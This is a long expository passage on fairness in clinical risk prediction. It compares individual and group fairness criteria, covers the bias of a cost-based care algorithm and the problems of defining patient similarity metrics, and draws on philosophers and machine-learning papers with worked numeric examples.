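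The American model that used the cost of care as a proxy for the need for care presents the same problem in medicine. It treated patients with similar expected costs alike, but it did not treat equally ill patients alike. The concept of similarity does not determine whether to compare patients by cost or by illness. Illness is the better measure because the programme should help people who are ill.

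People who agree that like cases should be treated alike can still choose incompatible criteria. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry points out that both sides of the COMPAS dispute could appeal to this principle. One side could ask that people who behave alike get the same scores, and the other that people with the same score be equally likely to reoffend. The same disagreement can arise in the example of groups P and Q, even though every patient's score was correct. The model treated like patients differently if "alike" means having the condition, because it missed a larger share of cases in Q, but it treated like patients alike if the word means having the same risk.

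The legal scholar Peter Westen went further in *The Empty Idea of Equality* (1982). He argued that once people have supplied the values that make two cases alike, the principle of equality adds nothing. Suppose a clinic's rule is to treat everyone with a risk of 25% or more. If its doctors apply the rule correctly to each patient, patients with equal risks will get equal treatment without anyone comparing them. Westen also thought that talk of equality caused confusion and that people should abandon it.

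### What the principle can still do

Westen's critics accept much of this but reject the conclusion. In *In Defense of Equality*, Chemerinsky (1983) replied that the argument shows only the obvious point that equality is insufficient by itself. Chemerinsky holds that equality is still necessary because we need the concept to recognise that a difference in treatment matters at all. Many political philosophers similarly start from a presumption of equality, under which anyone who favours an unequal distribution has to justify it. The managers of the two hospitals would then have to explain why one high-risk patient gets treatment and another does not. They could say that hospital B has no blood test, which explains how the difference arose, but they would still have to justify leaving hospital B without one.

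The principle also matters when other reasons don't settle a decision. Marmor (2004), in *Should Like Cases be Treated Alike?*, considers a judge who could justifiably send an armed robber to prison for anything from 8 to 12 years. An earlier court gave 10 years for a nearly identical crime. No reason about the crime itself favours 10 over 12, so the only possible argument for 10 is that the earlier robber got it. Westen would be right that comparison adds nothing if a rule already settled the sentence, but no rule does in Marmor's case.

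Treatment thresholds are often like this. Even after a full discussion of benefits and harms, there may be no decisive argument for an ADNEX threshold of 10% over one of 12%. A hospital could defend using either one consistently, but a woman with a risk of 11% could still object if it switched between them from one patient to the next.

Treating like cases alike reassures people that the judge is not biased against them, but Marmor doubts that this is a strong reason for courts to do it. Published reasons and appeals may reassure people better, and a biased judge can nearly always find some difference between two cases. The second problem is smaller for a prediction model with a fixed threshold, since it gives the same recommendation whenever the recorded data are the same, but the problem returns when doctors override the recommendation.

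Fleisher considers a more practical defence, in which the similarity metric records moral judgements that people have already made and the Lipschitz condition helps to find decisions that conflict with them. The condition then no longer defines fairness, but it is useful if the judgements fit together into a single metric. Fleisher thinks that for many tasks they will not, because some values have no common measure. Poe and El Mestari (2023), in *The Flawed Foundations of Fair Machine Learning*, likewise describe individual fairness as a tool for applying a notion of fairness that people have defined by other means. They point out that inconsistent results can also indicate unreliable data or a relevant fact that nobody collected. At the two hospitals, that fact is the result of the missing blood test.

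### The same ideal applied to groups

Eva accepts the ideal behind similar treatment, that people should be treated differently only if there is a relevant and proportionate difference between them, but argues that it should be applied to groups. Applying it to individuals requires a measure of how similar they are, and Eva thinks neither human judges nor another algorithm can provide one in a principled way. Groups are easier to compare. Two groups are similar with respect to a disease to the extent that their base rates, the shares of their members who have it, are similar.

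Eva's criterion, base rate tracking, requires the difference between two groups' average scores to equal the difference between their base rates:

mean S in group a − mean S in group b = P(Y = 1 | A = a) − P(Y = 1 | A = b)

The criterion requires the groups' average scores to differ by no more than their base rates do, which is the Lipschitz condition applied to groups instead of individuals, and by no less, which is the inverse condition. The scores of P and Q pass because their averages, 0.20 and 0.15, differ by exactly as much as the base rates, 20% and 15%. A model that gave everyone in P and Q the same score would fail.

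In the UK Biobank diabetes study, about 6.2% of Asian participants and 2.0% of White participants developed the disease, so a model's average scores for the two groups should differ by 4.2 percentage points. The model without ethnicity underestimated Asian participants' risk, so the difference between its average scores was probably too small.

Base rate tracking is a weaker requirement than calibration. If a model is calibrated within each group, each group's average score equals its base rate, so the model also satisfies base rate tracking. But a model can satisfy base rate tracking without being calibrated. Adding 0.1 to every score in P and Q makes all the scores wrong but leaves the difference between the averages at 0.05, so the model still passes. It would fail a version Eva mentions that uses ratios, because the ratio of the averages would fall from 1.33 to 1.2 while the ratio of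 the base rates stayed at 1.33. Neither version removes the conflicts between group criteria. Eva cites a proof that base rate tracking and equalised odds are incompatible in all but trivial cases.

### Swapped scores

Averages can hide errors within a group. Eva discusses a case in which an accurate model's scores are swapped between two members of the same group, one well qualified for a loan and one poorly qualified. The group's average stays the same, so the scores still satisfy base rate tracking. Checking the Lipschitz condition could reveal the swap, because it would compare the well-qualified person with a similar applicant who kept the right score.

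Eva denies that this is a real advantage for individual fairness, since the Lipschitz condition can detect the swap only with a suitable similarity metric. Eva also argues that a swap need not be unfair to the group, because one member gains what another loses. If someone made the swap to spoil the group's record, the injustice would lie in the intention, which no statistical criterion can detect. Eva adds that base rate tracking can be used alongside other group criteria, which would reveal the problem in realistic cases with many swaps.

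That is correct when many patients swap scores. If 50 of group P's high-risk patients swap scores with 50 of its low-risk patients, the average score is still 0.20, but only 25% of the patients with a score of 0.3 now have the condition, and sensitivity falls from 75% to 62.5%. An auditor would notice both changes. If only one pair swapped, 29.9% of patients with a score of 0.3 would have the condition instead of 30%, a difference that no audit could distinguish from chance. A high-risk patient who loses treatment because of a swap is harmed equally in both cases.

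Eva's answer fails in the two-hospital example. Hospital B replaced its patients' scores with their average, which, unlike swapping them, preserves calibration. The two groups have the same error rates and the same average score, so the scores satisfy base rate tracking and every criterion Eva would combine with it. The hospitals also satisfy base rate tracking when compared with each other, because both have an average score of 0.2 and a base rate of 20%, so only a comparison of their error rates would reveal the fault.

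Eva could fairly respond that the Lipschitz condition does no better without a measure of true risk, which nobody at hospital B has. But that objection is about applying the individual criterion, and it does not show that the group criteria capture the same complaint. Eva's point that a swap need not wrong the group suggests that they don't, since hospital B's high-risk patients have a grievance that neither group shares as a whole.

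### Whether the two kinds of fairness really conflict

Binns (2020) argues in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* that people who see the two kinds of fairness as conflicting are wrong about where the disagreement lies. He imagines an employer who adjusts a model because it favours men. A man who is then denied an interview points out that women with very similar qualifications got one. The employer appears to have sacrificed individual fairness to achieve group fairness.

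Whether those women are similar to the man depends, however, on why men's and women's qualifications differ. Binns works through this with university admissions. If admissions staff believe that discrimination costs one group an average of 100 points on a test, they can count an applicant from that group with 1500 points as similar to someone from another group with 1600. The same belief could lead them to adopt statistical parity. If they believe instead that the difference comes from people's own choices, they can leave the scores alone or require equal calibration. Each belief can therefore be expressed at either level:

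| Assumed cause of the difference between groups | Individual criterion | Group criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Personal choices | Similarity metric without adjustment | Equal calibration |
| Unjust structures | Similarity metric adjusted for group | Statistical parity |

Group and individual fairness conflict when people compare criteria from different rows, such as an unadjusted metric and statistical parity. Binns concludes that both can reflect the same moral concerns, namely that decisions should be consistent and that people should not be worse off through no fault of their own.

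The table needs changing for medicine, because injustice can affect patients' data in two ways. It can distort the records, as it did in the model based on the cost of care. A Black patient with lower past costs may be as ill as a White patient with higher ones, so an adjusted metric is appropriate. But injustice can also make people ill. If deprivation has raised a group's risk of diabetes, the higher risk is real, and a model that removed it would deprive people of treatment they need. Eva accounts for this by separating prediction from decision. An algorithm may fairly give higher scores to a disadvantaged group with a higher base rate, while the people who act on the scores give that group preference. Like statistical parity, this preference suits scarce goods better than treatments that can do harm.

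Two criteria that rest on the same assumption can still give different results. In the two-hospital example, there is no difference between the groups to correct for, so Binns's table would allow either an unadjusted metric or equal calibration. The model would fail an unadjusted metric based on true risk but pass equal calibration. Binns acknowledges that the two kinds of measure differ in implementation, and here that difference determines whether anyone discovers the fault affecting hospital B's patients.

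### Judging a patient by other patients

People drawn to individual fairness may want something stronger than consistency. They may want each person assessed on their own circumstances, without any reliance on generalisations. Binns calls this individual justice, which German lawyers know as *Einzelfallgerechtigkeit*, or justice in the particular case. It too has a source in Aristotle, who wrote that some matters of human conduct do not allow correct general statements.

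By this standard, an individually fair model is no better than any other, because it gives everyone with the same recorded data the same result, based on what happened to earlier people with similar data. Binns therefore describes individual fairness as a fine-grained kind of group generalisation, in which each group consists of the people at one point in the metric's space. UTICalc, for example, sorts children into 64 such groups. Binns suggests that people who reject all generalisation should reconsider whether to use machine learning for such decisions.

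Medicine can't follow that advice very far, because a doctor who replaced the model would also generalise from other patients. Suppose a mother says that her feverish child cries when passing urine, which is not among UTICalc's six questions. A good doctor would take this into account, but only because other children who cried this way have turned out to have infections. The doctor would be using more information about this child but still judging the child by others. Clinical trials and textbooks also generalise from other patients. If judging patients by other patients were always unfair, nearly all diagnosis would be unfair.

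A weaker demand is more reasonable. Some philosophers ask decision-makers to supplement coarse statistics with finer ones, which would require the doctor to listen to the mother. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry on algorithmic fairness reports that others accept generalisations about groups as long as the decision-maker also considers how individuals have distinguished themselves through their own choices. Considering those choices matters more for predictions about conduct than for predictions about the body. If a hospital refuses a patient a place in a rehabilitation programme because people from the same neighbourhood often drop out, the patient can object that the hospital has ignored the patient's own record and intentions. A tumour has no intentions, so this objection has little force against ADNEX.

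Discretion is also an imperfect way to achieve individual justice. The entry describes a study of American judges who could depart from a risk tool's bail recommendations. They were more likely to override the tool and demand cash bail for Black defendants than for White ones. Doctors who override a risk score for reasons particular to the patient could likewise do so more readily for some groups than for others.

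The objection to generalisation is strongest where a doctor doesn't need to generalise. The probability of a patient's future illness has to be estimated from data on other people, because nobody can observe that illness in advance. But the doctor can ask the patient what she thinks of the possible outcomes. A clinic that applies one threshold to every woman with an ovarian tumour relies on an average of those views when it could have asked each woman for her own.

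## What should count as similarity between patients

Two women with the same risk can give different answers when a clinic asks what they think of the possible outcomes. Whoever sets the similarity metric then has to decide whether, and how much, that difference should count. In *The long road to fairer algorithms*, Kusner and Loftus (2020) call the definition of "similar" the main issue with individual fairness and think it makes the idea hard to use in practice.

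### Four measures and one pair of patients

The two-hospital example compared patients by their true risk and assumed that treatment brings everyone the same benefits and harms, so patients with equal risks also gained equally from treatment. Among real patients, risk, need and benefit can diverge.

Suppose Anna and Beth, both 60, ask about a drug that would reduce either woman's risk of a heart attack by a quarter. Their clinic's model predicts this risk from age, sex, blood pressure, cholesterol and smoking, and the two women have the same values for all five. Anna's true ten-year risk is 10%, but Beth's is 20% because she has an inherited condition that she has never been tested for. Anna also has four chronic illnesses that don't affect her heart, and Beth has one such illness.

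| What the metric compares | Anna | Beth | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts the model uses | Same | Same | Alike |
| True risk | 10% | 20% | Beth higher |
| Need, as the number of chronic illnesses | 4 | 1 | Anna higher |
| Expected benefit of the drug | 2.5 points | 5 points | Beth higher |

If the drug's side effects are as bad as a 3-point rise in risk, Beth should take it and Anna should not. Patients with different risks can also have the same expected benefit. If Beth has a gene variant that halves the drug's effect, her expected benefit falls to 2.5 points, the same as Anna's, although Beth's risk is still twice Anna's.

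The right measure depends on what the clinic is allocating. Need is the obvious measure for home visits by a nurse. For the drug, expected benefit is the strongest candidate, because it is the reason for prescribing the drug. It is also the hardest of the four to estimate, since it depends on what would happen to the same woman with and without the drug, and the clinic can observe only one of those outcomes.

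Expected benefit also has a moral weakness. Fleisher objects to merit-based fairness because oppressive social structures affect who has merit, so a method that rewards merit is likely to reproduce the effects of those structures. Expected benefit is open to the same objection. A patient who cannot afford the bus fare to a rehabilitation programme can expect to benefit less from it than a richer patient with the same illness. A metric based on benefit would count the two as different and allow the hospital to prefer the richer patient, even though it could pay the poorer patient's fare.

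### Equal costs, unequal illness

The American model that used the cost of care as a proxy for need shows the harm a badly chosen measure can do. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, had access to the model's inputs and scores, and to the later outcomes of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital used the scores to find patients for a programme that offered dedicated nurses and extra appointments. The hospital automatically identified everyone in the top 3% for enrolment, and asked doctors to consider others whose scores were above the 55th percentile.

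The model treated similar patients similarly if similarity is judged by cost. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, the following year's care cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But at the score that triggered automatic enrolment, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Obermeyer and colleagues traced this difference to spending. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients' care cost $1,801 less a year. The model did not use race, so removing race could not have helped.

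They then trained new models on the same data, changing only the outcome to be predicted. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost and 26.7% when it predicted active chronic conditions. Doctors' judgement did little to correct the original scores. Of the patients who entered the programme, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked at random among patients with similar scores, a difference well within chance. Picking the patients with the most predicted illness at each score would have raised the share to 26.9%. The University of Chicago Booth School of Business reports that the manufacturer confirmed the bias in data on more than 3.5 million patients and worked with the researchers on a version that combined predictions of cost and health.

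The number of chronic conditions is a better measure of health than dollars spent, but a condition is counted only after a doctor diagnoses it, so patients with poor access to doctors may still look too healthy. Blood tests and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients were sicker at the same score, so the main finding is unlikely to come from how the conditions were counted. The programme also assumed, as Obermeyer and colleagues openly state, that the patients with the greatest needs would benefit most, but the example of Anna and Beth shows that this does not always hold.

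Comparing patients on more of their recorded features does not solve the problem. In *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) trained two models to predict cost, using a synthetic version of the same data released by Obermeyer and colleagues. One model used all 150 available predictors, and the other used 128, leaving out past spending and demographics. At every programme size, selecting patients with the smaller model enrolled more of those who would have at least three chronic diseases the following year. It also enrolled more Black patients.

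Past spending helps predict future spending, but a difference in past spending between two equally ill patients may mainly reflect which of them found it easier to see a doctor. Including past spending in a similarity metric would increase the measured distance between those two patients. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, developers should leave out a predictor if, among otherwise similar people, it tends to be higher when the proxy is higher but lower when the true outcome is higher, or the reverse. Developers need to know something about the true outcome to apply this rule, but they usually use a proxy because they have no record of that outcome.

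### The dilemma about true risk

A clinic could try to avoid proxies by setting d equal to the difference in true risk, but the metric would then contain almost everything the model is supposed to find out. Suppose patients X, Y and Z have d(X, Y) = 0.1, d(Y, Z) = 0.1 and d(X, Z) = 0.2. Y's risk must then be midway between the other two. If the three risks average 0.2, Y's risk is 0.2 and the others are 0.1 and 0.3, so the clinic only has to learn whether X or Z is at higher risk. A clinic that had this metric for all its patients could work out their risks from it and would not need a prediction model.

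A clinic without a similarity metric could estimate one from its own model's scores, but those scores would then automatically pass the fairness test, because they would be compared with themselves. If the clinic estimated the metric from a second model instead, the scores could fail. But if the two models disagree about Anna and Beth, the clinic cannot tell which is wrong, because nobody can observe either woman's true risk.

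Any other choice of d may rule out accurate prediction. Suppose the condition applies to the scores themselves, with D as the difference between two scores. If r is a patient's true risk, correct scores satisfy the condition only when

|r(x) − r(y)| ≤ d(x, y), for every pair of patients x and y

A metric based on the five recorded facts puts Anna and Beth at distance 0 and so requires equal scores. If the clinic later tested Beth for the inherited condition, it could not use the result until someone changed the metric. With d = 0.05, the permitted scores closest to the truth are 0.125 for Anna and 0.175 for Beth, both wrong. With d = 0.15, the correct scores of 0.10 and 0.20 would pass, but so would 0.10 and 0.25. A regulator who wanted to permit accurate scores and rule out errors would again need to know the true risks.

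The dilemma is less serious when an auditor has better information than the model had, such as the blood test missing at hospital B. It also matters less where people have good reason to forbid an accurate prediction. Dwork and colleagues mention that life insurers have experimented with estimating applicants' risk of disease from data on their food purchases and exercise habits. A metric based only on medical condition would require an insurer to treat two equally healthy applicants alike, whatever food they bought. This would make the insurer's predictions less accurate, which many people would see as the purpose of the rule. But Anna and Beth, who have to decide whether to take a drug, gain nothing from less accurate scores.

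### When sex, age or ancestry is a relevant difference

Liu, Ning and colleagues (2023), in *A translational perspective towards clinical AI fairness*, complain that researchers studying fairness in general expect decisions not to be influenced by attributes that doctors cannot ignore. Age matters to nearly every clinical decision. Men have a higher risk than women of non-small-cell lung cancer, the most common type of lung cancer, but Liu and colleagues warn that it is hard to know whether biology explains the whole difference or some unknown bias contributes to it.

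Their example of a disputed attribute is the Kidney Donor Profile Index, which the American transplant network uses to judge donated kidneys. Until the network removed race from the index in October 2024, it predicted a higher risk of failure for a kidney from a Black donor than for one from an otherwise identical donor, so fewer kidneys from Black donors qualified. Critics called this biased. Research had suggested that certain genetic factors might justify the difference, and Liu and colleagues wanted the index to use those factors instead of race. Such a metric would treat two kidneys with the same genetic factors as alike whatever the donors' race. It would also distinguish between two Black donors if only one had the factors, which an index based on race can't do.

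Sometimes ancestry predicts an outcome because of the care people receive or seek. Studies in Singapore found worse outcomes from breast cancer among Malaysian women than among other ethnic groups. Researchers found that these women were more hesitant, for cultural reasons, to have examinations and treatment, so doctors diagnosed their cancers later. If a clinic records how advanced each tumour is, it has much less reason to count ethnicity as a difference between two patients. It also has a reason to encourage earlier examinations, which it might never have discovered if it had only adjusted the model until the groups' results matched.

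Depression after childbirth calls for the opposite approach. American doctors have underdiagnosed it among minority women on Medicaid, so these women look healthier in the records than they are. Liu and colleagues think developers should keep ethnicity in the data and use it to correct the bias. A suitable metric would bring an undiagnosed minority woman closer to a White woman who has the diagnosis. It would use ethnicity as evidence of how reliable the records are, without treating the two women's depression as different.

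### Measures built for personalised prediction

Researchers who fit a separate model to each patient have already had to turn similarity into a formula. The cosine similarity that Krikella and Dubin use is

cos(x, y) = Σ xₚyₚ / (√Σxₚ² × √Σyₚ²)

where xₚ and yₚ are the two patients' values for predictor p. It equals 1 when the patients' arrows point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The length of the arrows makes no difference. If a developer records each measurement as a distance from the average, a patient who is slightly above average on everything has a similarity of 1 with a patient who is ten times as far above average on everything. The second patient may be much sicker.

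*A New Trained Supervised Method for Calculating Patient Similarity* (Kim and Dubin, 2026) repeats another example of how cosine similarity can mislead. Patient A has the values (1, 2, 0), patient B has (0, 1, 0) and patient C has (1, 2, 2). A matches C on two of the three predictors and B on only one, yet A's cosine similarity is higher with B (0.894) than with C (0.745).

Their remedy is to multiply each term in the three sums by a weight wₚ. The weights come from a regression on past patients' outcomes, so strong predictors get more weight and those that seem not to matter get none. If the third predictor in the example had no bearing on the outcome, its weight would be 0. With equal weights on the other two, the similarity of A and C would rise to 1, while that of A and B would stay at 0.894.

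Kim and Dubin tested the method on simulated patients with 20 predictors, of which only ten affected the outcome, and on records from American intensive care units. These are the results for plain cosine similarity and for the better of their two weighted versions:

| Test | Measure | Plain cosine | Weighted cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, outcome in 50% | AUROC | 0.879 | 0.942 |
| | Calibration error | 0.100 | 0.084 |
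| Simulation, outcome in 10% | Precision-recall area | 0.633 | 0.776 |
| | Calibration error | 0.029 | 0.057 |
| Intensive care, death in 11% | Precision-recall area | 0.456 | 0.465 |
| | Calibration error | 0.020 | 0.020 |

Half of the predictors in the simulations were useless, which favoured a method that discards such predictors. On the real patients the gain was slight, and the confidence intervals overlapped almost completely. In the simulation with the rarer outcome, weighting nearly doubled the calibration error, so a doctor who compares scores with a treatment threshold might reasonably prefer the unweighted version in that case.

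Joakimsen, Lund and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction of Oswestry Disability Index and Numeric Rating Scale scores*, built a measure that doctors and patients could use directly. It searches the Norwegian register of spine surgery for the 50 earlier patients most like a new one and shows how they were doing a year after their operations. The distance is

d(x, y) = Σ wₚ |xₚ − yₚ|

This is a weighted Manhattan distance, which adds up the differences between patients one predictor at a time. The weights reflect how much each of 22 predictors contributed to a separate model of the patients' disability after surgery. Joakimsen and colleagues also set limits by hand. Matches must be of the same sex, within five years of the patient's age and within five points of the patient's score on a 100-point disability scale. For 97% of test patients, the search found 50 matches within these limits.

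Distances to the nearest matches were about the same for women and men, for different levels of education, and for native and non-native speakers of Norwegian. That is reassuring, but the distances cover only the recorded predictors. Native language was not among them, so a non-native speaker's 50 matches may be mostly native speakers with different prospects. The separate prediction model, which used the same 22 predictors, underestimated how much non-native speakers would improve. Among patients with a narrowed spinal canal, its average error was 4.3 points for non-native speakers and 0.3 for native speakers. Joakimsen and colleagues still consider the model fair, because the differences between groups were smaller than the disability scale's measurement error of about 6 points. But measurement error in single patients tends to cancel out in a group's average, which weakens this defence.

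### Patients who look alike only on paper

Missing answers in the spine register can also make different patients look alike. Of the patients with a narrowed spinal canal, 23% did not answer whether they had applied for disability benefits. Joakimsen and colleagues followed the register's convention and assumed that these patients had not applied. On that predictor, someone who had applied but skipped the question is therefore at distance 0 from someone who answered no. The researchers also treated missing entries for muscle weakness as normal strength, and 93% of patients with a narrowed canal had no entry. They filled most other gaps with values from similar patients, which can make people with incomplete records look more typical than they are.

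These conventions may often be right, because doctors tend not to write down what they did not find. But an entry can be missing for different reasons. One patient has no heart tracing on file because the doctor saw no reason for one, and another because the nearest clinic had no appointments. A metric computed from the file treats them as the same. Anna and Beth looked identical for this reason, and so did the patients at hospital B. Two equally ill patients can also look different because one has had more tests and so received more diagnoses.

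A developer could make "unknown" a separate value, some distance from "no", so that an unexamined patient would no longer look the same as one recorded as "no". But the Lipschitz condition would then allow a hospital to treat two patients differently because it had tested only one of them.

### Why accuracy is not enough

Dwork and colleagues hoped that medicine might already have a suitable metric. Their example was AALIM, an IBM cardiology project that looked for earlier patients similar to a new one and showed the doctor what other physicians had concluded about them. It compared heart ultrasound videos, heart sounds, electrocardiograms and written reports. Dwork and colleagues thought AALIM could be a starting point, but acknowledged that it did not yet provide the distances between patients that their method needs. Fleisher replies that such a system is unlikely to include the moral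 judgements that a fairness metric requires.

The moral judgement may be easy for a narrow question of diagnosis. Two patients with the same heart disease should get the same diagnosis, so a fair metric would need little more than a system that recognises the disease well. But AALIM drew on physicians' past opinions. If those physicians had tended to overlook heart disease in women, a woman's closest matches would include other women whose disease they had overlooked, and the system would repeat the error. Treatment also raises questions of need and benefit, which cannot be answered from ultrasound videos.

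Measures tuned for prediction have two more limitations as fairness metrics. First, choosing the 50 nearest patients requires only their order, so it makes no difference whether the nearest is at a distance of 0.01 or 0.5, but the Lipschitz condition depends on the distance itself. Second, the weights reflect what improves accuracy on average. Kim and Dubin describe an earlier measure that gave weights of 0.1 each to age and sex and 0.4 each to laboratory tests and diagnoses. Its developers had compared three sets of weights and kept the one that predicted best. Such a comparison cannot establish whether sex ought to count for a tenth of the difference between two patients. Some researchers therefore ask clinicians to judge similarity and try to learn a metric from their answers.

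### Too many features

It might seem that a long enough list of facts would eventually capture everything relevant about a patient. But as the list grows, patients become almost equally distant from one another. Suppose every fact is a yes or a no, each equally likely and unrelated to the rest, and the distance between two patients is the number of facts on which they disagree. In a database of 100,000 patients, the distances from a new patient would be roughly as follows:

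| Facts recorded | Average distance | Range for at least 95% of patients | Nearest patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 2 to 8 | 0 |
| 100 | 50 | 40 to 60 | 28 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 469 to 531 | 430 |

Suppose a database describes 100,000 people by independent yes/no facts, each true of half of them. With ten facts, about 98 people match a new patient exactly. With a thousand, even the nearest person differs from the patient on about 430 facts, compared with about 500 for a person picked at random. Real medical facts overlap (people with diabetes tend to have high blood sugar and take certain drugs), so a thousand of them behave like a much smaller number of independent ones, and the gap between the nearest person and a random one is wider than in this example.

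When nearly all distances between patients are the same, the Lipschitz condition constrains nearly every pair equally. If the developer scales the distances so that a typical pair is 1 apart, almost any two patients may receive opposite treatment. If a typical pair is 0.05 apart, the chances of treatment for almost any two patients must be within about 5 percentage points of each other, however different their illnesses.

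Patients with rare conditions fare worst. Suppose one fact among the thousand reveals a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Sharing that fact brings two patients closer by 1, while chance differences in the other facts commonly move them 16 closer or further apart. The ten or so people in the database who have the disease would therefore be scattered among the other 100,000. A developer could give the fact a large weight, but a method that learns weights from average accuracy is unlikely to, because the fact matters for so few patients. Even with a perfect measure, about 40 of the patients in a list of 50 matches would not have the disease, because only about ten people in the database do.

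Dwork and colleagues prove a related limit for the ratio version of their condition. In clinical terms, they consider rules that assign each patient the care designed for someone in the data, ideally the patient's own, and the loss is the distance between those two people. The condition forces a rule to spread its choices over a patient's neighbours. In a space of dimension k, doubling the distance from a patient can take in about 2ᵏ times as many people, which is 4 times as many if k is 2 and 1,024 times if k is 10. As k grows, distant patients increasingly outnumber near ones, so the rule is more likely to choose care designed for someone unsuitable. Dwork and colleagues show that for some populations, every rule that satisfies the condition has an average loss at least proportional to k.

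### Values without a common scale

Even a clinic with good records, a short list of relevant facts and no proxies could not construct a similarity metric if, as Fleisher argues, the values at stake have no common measure. In his example, a university has to choose between two applicants with the same grades and the same test score of 1300. Bridget has volunteered for charity and Claire has won science competitions, and the admissions committee cannot decide between them. Claire then retakes the test and scores 1320, but the committee still cannot decide, which seems reasonable. If the two had been exactly equal before, the extra 20 points should have decided the choice in Claire's favour.

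A metric cannot represent this. Let A be an ideal applicant, B Bridget, C Claire with her old score and C⁺ Claire with her new one. The committee's judgements imply that

d(A, B) = d(A, C)

d(A, B) = d(A, C⁺)

d(A, C⁺) < d(A, C)

The two equations imply that d(A, C⁺) equals d(A, C), which contradicts the last line. A transplant committee could face the same problem if one candidate would live longer with a new liver and the other had waited longer. An extra month of expected survival need not determine who should get the liver.

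Fleisher considers several replies. Some philosophers have developed decision theories that allow for two options to be neither better, worse nor equal, but using these theories requires giving up other plausible principles, and it is unclear how to derive a metric from them. Another reply is to replace distances with a partial ranking of who is more similar to whom. Rankings don't show how large a difference is, so they put weaker limits on how people are treated. Bridget would also have to be tied with both versions of Claire in this ranking, although Claire's application has clearly improved.

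Another possible reply is that group fairness has the same problem. Fleisher thinks it does not, because comparing error rates between groups requires knowing only who belongs to which group. That is true of equalised odds but less true of subgroup net benefit, which weighs benefits against harms.

Clinicians make such judgements all the time, which suggests a more modest reading of Fleisher's argument. Those who choose a threshold for ADNEX weigh missed cancers against needless operations, though they disagree widely about how much weight each should get. A regulator could likewise accept a range of defensible distances between two patients and use the largest as the limit on how far their predictions may differ. The committee's indecision would then imply that the distances are uncertain rather than that they are equal. However, patients would get the least protection where people disagree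 most about what matters.

Dwork and colleagues raise the possibility that people could help define the metric that applies to them, and leave open whether different metrics for different people would make sense. In a clinic, this could take account of patients' own views of the possible outcomes. But the Lipschitz condition requires a single distance for each pair of patients. Suppose the distance between Anna and Beth is 0.1 based on Anna's priorities and 0.4 based on Beth's. If the clinic uses the smaller number, Anna's priorities limit how far Beth's treatment can differ from Anna's.

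## Learning a similarity metric from clinicians and data

A doctor may recognise that two patients are similar without being able to write down a formula for similarity. Most attempts to obtain a metric rely on this ability. In *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness*, Ilvento (2019) assumes that people can identify fairness even if they cannot describe it, and builds the metric from their answers to simple questions. This approach depends heavily on which questions people can answer consistently.

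### What to ask an expert

The most direct approach is to ask clinicians to rate how far apart two patients are on a scale from 0 to 1. Few people are used to making such judgements. A hundred patients form 4,950 pairs, and the ratings have to be consistent with each other. For example, if X is 0.1 from Y and Y is 0.1 from Z, then X and Z can be at most 0.2 apart. It is easier to compare three patients and decide whether the first is more like the second or the third.

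Ilvento's method relies mainly on such comparisons. It takes one patient, r, as a reference, and an expert compares the others two at a time, each time choosing the one closer to r, until all of them are in order of distance from r. For 100 patients this takes fewer than 600 comparisons. The expert then gives numerical distances from r for a few patients along the order, adding more only where neighbouring numbers differ by more than a set tolerance. The estimated distance between any two patients x and y is

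D(x, y) = |d(r, x) − d(r, y)|

Apart from rounding, this estimate never exceeds the true distance. An underestimate makes the Lipschitz condition stricter, so a rule that satisfies it with the estimated distances also satisfies it with the true ones. But the condition can become far too strict. Suppose the true metric is the difference in risk, the reference patient has a risk of 0.2, and two others have risks of 0.1 and 0.3. Both are 0.1 from the reference, so their estimated distance is 0 and the clinic would have to treat them alike. Ilvento addresses this by using several reference patients and keeping the largest estimate for each pair. If the patient with a risk of 0.1 becomes a second reference, the estimate rises to the correct 0.2.

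The method assumes a single expert, or several who agree about everything. The expert must have no explicit biases, never change their mind, and give numbers that match their comparisons. In a relaxed version, the numbers can be slightly wrong and the expert can declare a comparison too close to call. To extend the metric to new patients, Ilvento also assumes that an algorithm can learn to tell from a patient's data whether the patient is within a given distance of a reference patient.

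Mukherjee, Yurochkin and colleagues (2020), in *Two Simple Ways to Learn Individual Fairness Metrics from Data*, learn the metric from less structured input. Experts can pick out groups of similar people from existing data, or invent examples that deserve the same treatment as a particular real person. A cardiologist might, for instance, select twenty patients with equally severe heart failure. The metric must be a Mahalanobis distance, which has a weight for each measurement and each pair of measurements.

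Experts can also simply object to decisions. Gillen, Jung and colleagues (2018), in *Online Learning with an Unknown Fairness Metric*, imagine a regulator who "knows unfairness when he sees it" and points out pairs of people whose treatment differs too much, without stating by how much. They too assume that the regulator's judgements follow a Mahalanobis distance. Their algorithm learns from each objection, and the guaranteed limit on unfair decisions grows only logarithmically with the number of decisions, so going from a thousand decisions to a million would roughly double it. Bechavod, Jung and Wu (2020), in *Metric-Free Individual Fairness in Online Learning*, make no assumption about the metric's form, and *Monotone Individual Fairness* (2024) replaces the single regulator with panels of auditors.

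In medicine, this kind of objection comes after a patient has already been treated unfairly. The regulator also has to be able to detect the unfairness, and hospital B's records alone would not have revealed it.

Jung, Kearns and colleagues (2019), in *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation*, use people's judgements about pairs of individuals instead of a metric. For each pair, a person chooses one of four answers: both should get the same outcome, the first should do at least as well as the second, the second should do at least as well as the first, or there is no constraint. Unlike the Lipschitz condition, the second and third answers have a direction. People's answers can contradict each other. The algorithm looks for the most accurate model that keeps violations low on average, giving more weight to constraints that more people support.

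Suppose an expert says one patient should be at least as likely as another to get a heart scan, but the model gives the first patient a 50% chance and the second an 80% chance. If the developers tolerate gaps of up to 10 percentage points, this 30-point gap exceeds the tolerance by 20 points. The average excess over all the pairs has to stay below a second limit, so a few pairs can still have large violations.

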